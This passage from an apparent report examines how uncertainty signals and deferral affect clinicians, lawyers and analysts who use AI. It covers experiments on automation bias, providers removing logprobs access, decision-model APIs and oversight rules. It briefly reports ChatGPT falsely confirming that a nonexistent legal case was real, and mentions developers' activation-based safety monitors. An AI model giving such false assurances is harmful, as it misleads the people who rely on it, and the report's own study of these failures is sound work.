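Even with complete clarification, between 24% and 59% of the answers were wrong, because missing details in the question, which the probe detects, are only one cause of error. Liu and colleagues note that the probe can't detect when a clearly worded question is based on false medical information. A clinic could use the probe to reduce the number of cases that reach a doctor, but it would need another signal to decide which of the clarified answers a doctor should read.

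### What the simulations assume about the clinician

Most of these tests do not follow cases after they are deferred. The accuracy figures for the spine reports and the epilepsy visits cover only the cases left to the model, and Yang and Wu count a deferral as no decision. The pilot with 20 researchers is the exception, because people received the deferred cases.

An estimate of a whole clinic's errors must include the clinician's errors on the deferred cases. Simulations assume that the clinician performs on those cases as if no AI were involved. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, criticise deferral because it leaves the expert to decide the deferred cases without any assistance. They also warn that experts who see the machine's decisions may rely on them too much.

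The epilepsy study counts whatever the doctor prescribed as the right answer, so the assumption makes the specialist perfect by definition. If the system defers half of the visits in cohort B, the total is therefore 25 disagreements per 1,000 visits, all among the released cases. About 225 of the system's recommendations for the deferred visits are wrong. If the specialist also saw the recommendations for these visits and adopted a fifth of the wrong ones, this would add 45 errors and bring the total to 70, with the same signal and threshold. Only an experiment with clinicians, such as those in the next section, can show whether they would follow the system that often.

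## How clinicians act when the system defers to them

A clinician who receives a deferred case knows that an AI has assessed it and withheld a prediction, and may infer something from that. Simulations ignore this possibility. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested it in a preregistered experiment with 259 clinicians in nine US states (*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, 2025). Most were attending physicians, and about a quarter were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

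The clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in hospital patients. The possible causes included pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient could have any combination of these or none. The team wrote up 45 real cases. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to determine the right diagnoses. The clinicians rated from 0 to 100 how likely each condition was to be a cause, then chose treatments.

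Each clinician saw nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI model scored the three conditions before the clinician decided. This model, which was not a language model, used chest X-rays, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic data. The system showed every score to 125 of the clinicians. For the other 134, it replaced some scores with the message "the model defers to you".

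Jabbour and colleagues knew the true diagnoses and picked by hand which of the model's predictions to hide. Of its 135 predictions (three for each of the 45 patients), they selected 28 on which its average accuracy was 10%. Everyone who had AI input saw the other 107, on which its accuracy was 91%. Real uncertainty signals identify errors much less accurately. When GPT-4o's letter probabilities were used to select exam answers for review, only about a third of the selected answers were wrong. The study therefore measures how people respond to a nearly ideal deferral system and doesn't test any internal signal.

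### Accuracy and missed diagnoses

The table shows the results for the 28 selected predictions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Treatment accuracy | 64% (54–73) | 53% (42–63) | 58% (47–67) |
| Conditions missed, when present | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
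| Conditions diagnosed, when absent | 27% (14–45) | 43% (25–62) | 21% (10–37) |

Seeing the wrong predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points, a statistically significant drop even though the two intervals overlap. The intervals are wide partly because some patients are much harder to diagnose than others. This variation affects all three columns, so the study estimates the differences between them more precisely than the percentages themselves.

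With the predictions hidden, diagnostic accuracy was not significantly different from accuracy without AI, but the study could easily have missed a loss of a few points. Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI group only with the cases without AI, so they report no test of whether 64% is better than 56%. A hospital that already has an AI system would most want that test, because it would want to know whether hiding doubtful predictions helps. Random assignment also makes the comparison between the AI groups fair. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the other comparisons.

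Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% with deferral, a relative increase of 18% that was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by 35% in relative terms, which was significant. The evidence that deferral led clinicians to withhold needed treatments, such as antibiotics for pneumonia, is therefore stronger than the evidence that it led them to miss diagnoses.

Hiding the wrong predictions didn't reduce missed diagnoses compared with showing them. The whole gain in diagnostic accuracy came from fewer false diagnoses. Tang and Chen cite the study as showing that deferral "relocates error rather than removing it". This fairly describes the comparison with no AI, but deferral seems to have removed some errors compared with showing clinicians the wrong predictions.

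Seeing the other 107 predictions raised diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 85% in the group that saw every score and to 86% in the deferral group. Weighting the two sets by size gives an overall accuracy of about 77% without AI, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with deferral. On the 107 predictions, missed diagnoses fell from 27% without AI to 20% in the deferral group. That drop was not significant, but it means the total number of missed diagnoses may not have risen.

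### Why clinicians might miss more

Jabbour and colleagues suggest three reasons for the extra misses. The first is that clinicians may have taken a deferral as a hint that the condition was absent. To prevent this, the team made everyone in the deferral group answer a question about what a deferral meant before continuing. The correct answer was that the model may or may not have predicted the condition, and that the clinician should assess the patient independently. This check makes a complete misunderstanding unlikely, but a clinician could pass it and still be influenced by a blank space on the screen.

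Alternatively, the visible scores may have drawn attention away from the conditions whose scores were hidden. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure, pneumonia comes to mind more easily. The study didn't test this explanation, but one could do so by hiding all three scores for some patients, so that no condition stands out on the screen.

The team tested whether deferral made cases seem harder. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated the cases' average difficulty at 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with every prediction shown and 1.27 with deferral. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that a case that seems hard prompts slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. But they didn't measure how the clinicians were thinking, and an increase of 0.1 on this scale is small.

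All three explanations could apply to a language model that hides the doubtful items in a list of diagnoses. They apply less clearly to one that withholds its entire answer or, as in the guided deferral pilot, gives its reasons along with the case. The experiment was an online survey that took about 20 minutes, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients.

### Suppression with simulated clinicians

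Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, studied a model that predicts outcomes for emergency patients from their health records. A second model, the auditor, flags predictions that are likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, and the system hides them. The auditor is trained on the first model's predictions on the training data, so it may miss errors on new kinds of patient.

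Brown and colleagues used rules to simulate how AI would have changed clinicians' decisions, without any clinicians taking part. They took the original decisions from the records of two hospitals. The simulated clinician changes a decision only if the model predicts a worse outcome. The clinician always accepts this warning for patients who are elderly, take many medicines, have at least five chronic conditions or arrive with a severe complaint, and accepts it 20% of the time for everyone else.

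The triage task was to predict whether a patient would die or need intensive care within a day, and the discharge task was to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days. The table gives AUROCs, which here measure how well the decisions or predictions rank patients by their actual outcomes.

| Task and hospital | Model alone | Clinician alone | Clinician who sees all predictions | Clinician with the best suppression method |
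|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Suppressing some predictions worked better than showing them all when the clinicians were better than the model, and worse when the model was better. Hiding a prediction leaves clinicians to rely on their own judgement, which helps only if that judgement is more reliable than the model's on the hidden cases. A hospital would therefore have to measure how well its clinicians do without AI before deciding whether to hide predictions. The discharge results deserve some caution, because an AUROC above 0.9 is surprisingly high when decisions to admit or discharge are used to predict who will return within a month.

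The simulation can't show the change in errors that Jabbour and colleagues found, because a simulated clinician who sees no prediction keeps the original decision by definition. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consider how users would interpret a missing prediction, and call for a trial with real clinicians.

### Showing a confidence score

A system could show a doubtful answer with a confidence score instead of hiding it, and let the reader decide whether to rely on it. This helps only if people rely on the answer more when it is right than when it is wrong.

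*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single self-rated score for the whole answer, and a third saw a score for each step of the model's argument. The fourth saw every word shaded by its token probability, with darker red for less probable words. All four groups received the same answers and could check them through links or a web search.

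| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading by token probability | 89% | 57% | 65% |

People in every group agreed more often with right answers than with wrong ones, but no display significantly widened the gap. Token shading raised agreement with right and wrong answers by about the same amount, so it didn't improve accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

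People looked for outside evidence less often when they saw an uncertainty score for each step of the answer. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers suggest that participants who saw the scores used them to judge the answer's reliability instead. In a hospital, relying on the scores this way would be a mistake if they missed errors the model made confidently.

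The signals may partly explain the result. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to reflect how current methods behave, and these are often overconfident when the answer is wrong, so they didn't select answers on which the uncertainty was informative. Eight answers are too few to measure how good the signals were, so the experiment can't show whether a better signal would have helped. It also can't show how doctors would have used the same displays.

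Error signals can be weak in clinics, too. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that neither the model's confidence nor its entropy was associated with diagnostic accuracy, although its confidence rose during conversations with patients. That rise would have given a doctor no reason to trust the later diagnoses more.

Confidence scores from image classifiers affect clinicians. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, diagnose breast ultrasound images with help from a classifier that was right 81% of the time. When confidence scores were low, the clinicians trusted its suggestions less, agreed with them less and took longer. When scores were high, they trusted the suggestions more but diagnosed less accurately, which the researchers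 attribute to over-reliance. However, different images had different scores, so the effect of a score is hard to separate from that of the image.

Few other studies have tested such scores on clinicians. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes two that told participants how certain the AI was. In one, this information improved diagnosis overall but worsened it when the AI expressed high certainty. In the other, explanations of uncertain recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

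### When wrong advice looks well supported

Citations can have a similar effect to a high confidence score, because both suggest that an answer is reliable. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. In this study, CORA used the language model Llama-4 Scout. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 exam questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

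The physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table shows how their response to CORA's advice depended on whether they thought at least one citation supported the advice.

| Situation | Citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
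| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Citation support was a useful signal on average. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where a majority of the physicians thought a citation supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, most physicians who had been right gave up their own answer. Displaying a high confidence score next to a wrong answer could cause the same problem. The table doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds, because a physician who already leaned towards CORA's answer may have judged its sources more generously. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

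In the published counts, CORA's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the reviewing physician's final answer was right in 31 of those (34%). When CORA was right, the physician's final answer was wrong about 10% of the time. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, more often than the physicians who had its help.

These rates fit the earlier formula for reviewers who make mistakes, with $d = 0.34$ and $g = 0.10$. At the same prices as before, releasing an answer unread is cheaper when its risk is below

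$$\frac{0.01 + 0.10}{0.34 + 0.10} = 25\%$$

The threshold was 1% with perfect reviewers. A clinic shouldn't adopt the higher figure, because doctors reviewing real cases can examine the patient or order a test, which exam questions don't allow. But the calculation shows that a clinic can't assume a doctor's review makes a deferred answer safe.

#### Training and experience

Teaching doctors about AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

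Physicians who received error-free recommendations had a mean diagnostic score of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for physicians who received errors in half of their recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the second group's error-free recommendations had the same effect as the first group's, scores on the flawed cases were about 28 points lower. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice may have been larger, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

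The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how well the physicians would have done on their own. They also saw no confidence scores, and a low score beside each planted error might have prompted them to check more.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

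The suggestions for the first ten mammograms had all been correct, to make the system seem credible. A good deferral system could build trust in the same way, because the answers it still shows are right more often. Clinicians would then have less reason to check those answers, including the confident errors among them. Brown and colleagues warn of a similar problem with suppression, where clinicians who have learned to trust every visible prediction could accept errors that an outdated auditor fails to hide.

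Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists followed the AI's correct advice in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where their own answer was wrong (10%). They kept their own answer in 487 of the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong (86%). They resisted wrong advice more often than the physicians who used CORA, but the AI improved their accuracy very little. A hospital therefore can't use one system's reliance rate to predict the errors of another.

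### Lawyers and financial analysts

Comparable experiments with lawyers or financial analysts are hard to find. In law, the closest is *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), which surveyed 380 undergraduate law students about their experience of hallucinations, how often they verify AI output and whether their law school had trained them to use AI ethically. Because the survey relies on what students say they do, it can't show whether a confidence score would make them check the answers that need checking.

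In finance, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which 285 online participants in the US read personal-finance advice written in the style of an AI system, an expert or an online community. Each version gave the same facts and recommendations. Participants rated the advice's quality and how much they would trust and rely on it. The experiment also varied the stated source of the advice, but not the confidence attached to it, and it measured what people intended to do rather than whether they caught errors.

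The medical results may not carry over to law and finance. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a database within minutes, and an analyst can recalculate a percentage from the filing, whereas a doctor may have to wait days for a test result. Quick checks could reduce over-reliance, but only if people still make them when the system's confidence score is high. A law firm could test this by giving its lawyers drafts with planted errors, showing confidence scores to a random half of the lawyers, and comparing how many errors each group catches.

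## Use in running services: access, reports and rules

The confidence scores a law firm can show its lawyers depend on its access to the model. If the firm runs an open model on its own computers, it can read everything the model computes, including the activations that a probe needs. With a closed model, it gets the text and whatever else the provider returns through its API, the interface programs use to send requests. Providers often used to return token probabilities as logarithms, called logprobs, but OpenAI and Google have stopped doing so for many newer models.

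### Who still provides token probabilities

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explained how to get each output token's log probability and up to five likely candidates at each position. OpenAI has since archived the guide. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer whose team had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini reported losing logprobs and asked for other ways to score confidence. According to a reply, OpenAI had never offered them for reasoning models, starting with o1-preview. An error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* gives the same explanation.

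Customers could get logprobs from some models by turning reasoning off, but they would lose the better answers that reasoning can produce. The developer who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* did this and received logprobs for ordinary text, but none when the answer had to follow a fixed format, which makes the decisive token easy to find.

This workaround isn't possible with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Astra doesn't return logprobs, and customers can't turn off its reasoning or change its temperature. AI SDK's *OpenAI*, the documentation of a third-party programming toolkit, lists the limits on logprobs and temperature for all models from GPT-6 onwards. If that is right, these limits also apply to the versions for clinical questions that OpenAI released on 24 November.

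Google also restricted access to logprobs, but more abruptly. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, as a way to build more reliable applications. Later, a developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to two Gemini 3 models had worked until that day and then begun to fail. Another developer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that logprobs were still available from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the newer models. The reply on Google's forum was that this was intended and applied to all 3.X models, with no mention of Gemini 4.

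Anthropic's customers had no such signal to lose when Bentegeac and colleagues ran their test in 2024.

A clinic that depends on letter probabilities could therefore lose its deferral system without warning. It would have to review every answer until it had set a threshold for another signal, which requires new labelled cases. A contract with several months' notice would reduce this risk. Running an open model removes the risk, because nobody can withdraw the signal from a model the clinic already has.

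### What a buyer can still compute

| Signal | Model the buyer runs | Service that returns token probabilities | Service that returns only text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes | No | No |
| Answer-token probability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Entropy over tokens | Yes | Approximately, from the listed candidates | No |
| P(True) | Yes | Yes, if the reply is among the listed candidates | Roughly, by asking many times |
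| Self-consistency and semantic entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-rated confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asking a model the same question many times is a poor substitute for reading P(True) directly. If it replies "True" twenty times out of twenty, the underlying probability could still be as low as 0.86, by the same 95% bound used for error-free samples. Users can still measure agreement between repeated answers, but this misses confident errors.

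As described earlier, a hospital could also probe an open model that reads the closed model's answers, but this would still take labels.

A law firm that buys a finished research product has even less access, since it sees only what the vendor passes on. It would have to ask the vendor which model and which signal produce any confidence score the product shows, and what kind of legal question the score was tested on.

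### Probabilities as a product

Some providers now sell access to decision models, which take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability or a score instead of prose. TypeSafe's Jev was an early example, and OpenAI followed with an API in October 2026. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes the API as built on GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model. In *Release*, Willison (2026) asked the API whether a photograph of pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0.

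A hospital could give Luna a drafted answer and a treatment guideline and ask whether the two agree. This resembles P(True), except that Luna would usually be judging another model's text, so its probability would contain no information from that model's activations. Checking 1,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost only 20 cents at the price of 10 cents per million input tokens reported in *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

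The probabilities still need checking against labelled cases. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had Jev sort messages from a public dataset into 77 categories. Jev was right on 97.5% of the answers it gave a probability of 1.0, but on only 44% of those it gave a probability between 0.6 and 0.7.

At an error rate of 2.5%, skipping the review is worthwhile only if an error costs less than 40 times as much as a review. A misrouted support message might meet that condition, but a wrong answer in the earlier clinic example costs 100 times as much as a review. If Jev reports these probabilities as exactly 1.0, a bank can't remove the remaining errors by setting a stricter cut-off.

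Islam reduced the calibration error by a third with a single correction fitted to 50 labelled messages. The method, temperature scaling, adjusts all the probabilities with one number $T$:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15 become 0.49, 0.27 and 0.24. The order of the options never changes, so a message that Jev sent to the wrong category stays there.

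Choosing a threshold also requires labelled cases. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) tested six decision models on 100 apartment-leasing assistant logs that people had marked as passing or failing. They warn against using the default threshold of 0.5 without testing it. Three of the models, including OpenAI's, had thresholds at which they caught at least 80% of failures and at least 80% of their warnings were right. Because the test used only 100 logs, those rates may not hold exactly even on new logs from the leasing assistant, and a hospital would have less reason to expect them on its own cases.

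#### A medical version

Tang and Chen built OmniMed-Jev, a decision model for medical images that uses activations to score possible answers. The prompt lists the answers, each followed by a marker token, and a small scoring network turns the activations at each marker into a probability for that answer. For comparison, they trained the same base model, which has about 2.5 billion parameters, to write its answers as text, then calculated each possible answer's probability from its tokens.

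The decision model's calibration error was up to ten times lower than the text model's. Its balanced accuracy on 200 classification cases was similar (0.69, compared with 0.65), but it was worse at counting cells. The design of the output may not explain the whole improvement, because the decision model also had an extra trained component and learned from more labels per image. Tang and Chen state that their results are not evidence that the system is ready for clinics.

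They also cite an experiment by Sun and Xu in which swapping the descriptions attached to the option names changed a substantial share of another decision model's answers. A hospital could run the same test on its own questions before relying on the probabilities.

### Reports from services

A useful report from a running service would give the number of answers, the share people reviewed, the errors they found, and the errors in a random sample of the unreviewed answers.

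The public statements about decision models give much less detail. Box, which stores and processes business documents, tested OpenAI's service on 30 insurance certificates and sent lower-confidence cases to reviewers. In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, a Box executive reports that the service chose the next step about five times faster than OpenAI's standard API, with the same accuracy. The executive doesn't give the accuracy, the share of cases sent to reviewers or the number of errors the reviewers found. Even if the service had made no errors on the 30 certificates, its true error rate could be almost 10%. The other customers quoted there also describe gains in speed and cost, but none says how many errors people caught.

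Software companies already sell this kind of routing. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions* describes a preview feature that lets customers use probabilities to send each result to an automatic action, a human reviewer or a fallback. A bank can set up deferral with a few lines of code, but it must still measure for itself how many errors get past the threshold.

Developers also use activations to monitor their own models for safety. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that the interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

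### What the rules ask for

Even if a signal worked well, its use would have to comply with the rules on who is responsible for mistakes. The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in medical devices that require third-party assessment, AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, and AI that helps courts interpret the law. A law firm's research tool or an analyst's tool for reading company filings generally isn't high-risk.

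Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act doesn't require somebody to read every answer, so referring low-confidence answers to a person could be part of the oversight. This couldn't be the only oversight, because Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

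Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions for use. The developer can't establish that figure from confidence scores without labelled cases. If the system defers some cases, the figure would mean little unless the developer also stated what share of cases it covers.

As adopted, the Act applied these duties to uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a hospital or bank should check which dates are in force.

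#### Clinical software in the United States

US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently and not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026.

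A confidence score doesn't meet the condition about independent review, because "92% confident" doesn't give a doctor any reasons for a diagnosis that they could check, as a cited guideline and the patient's test results would. The score can still help the doctor decide which recommendations to examine most closely. A service that sends its most confident answers straight to patients falls outside this exemption, however good the scores are, because no professional reviews the answers.

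#### Lawyers

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have support in the law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had supplied was real, and it replied that it was. The case didn't exist, and the court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. A high probability from a better signal would have been more informative than ChatGPT's reply, but the lawyer would still have needed to look up the case.

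The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) gives lawyers more discretion over checking outside court filings. The appropriate degree of independent verification depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may need to check less when experience with a tool gives good reason to rely on it. A firm that had tested a confidence score on its own contract questions could use the results to justify lighter checks on some answers, though the lawyer would still be responsible if one of those answers was wrong.

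#### Banks

US banking regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, dealt with whether a model works as a whole. The regulators asked banks to have models validated by people independent of the developers, to monitor models in use and to compare their output with actual outcomes. A bank should check how far its regulator's current guidance covers generative models.

Under this approach, a bank could use a confidence score to choose which answers analysts read, if it had evidence that the answers released without review were accurate enough. But SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. A probe that estimates the chance of an error fits that definition, so the bank would have to validate the probe as well as the language model, using answers its analysts had checked.
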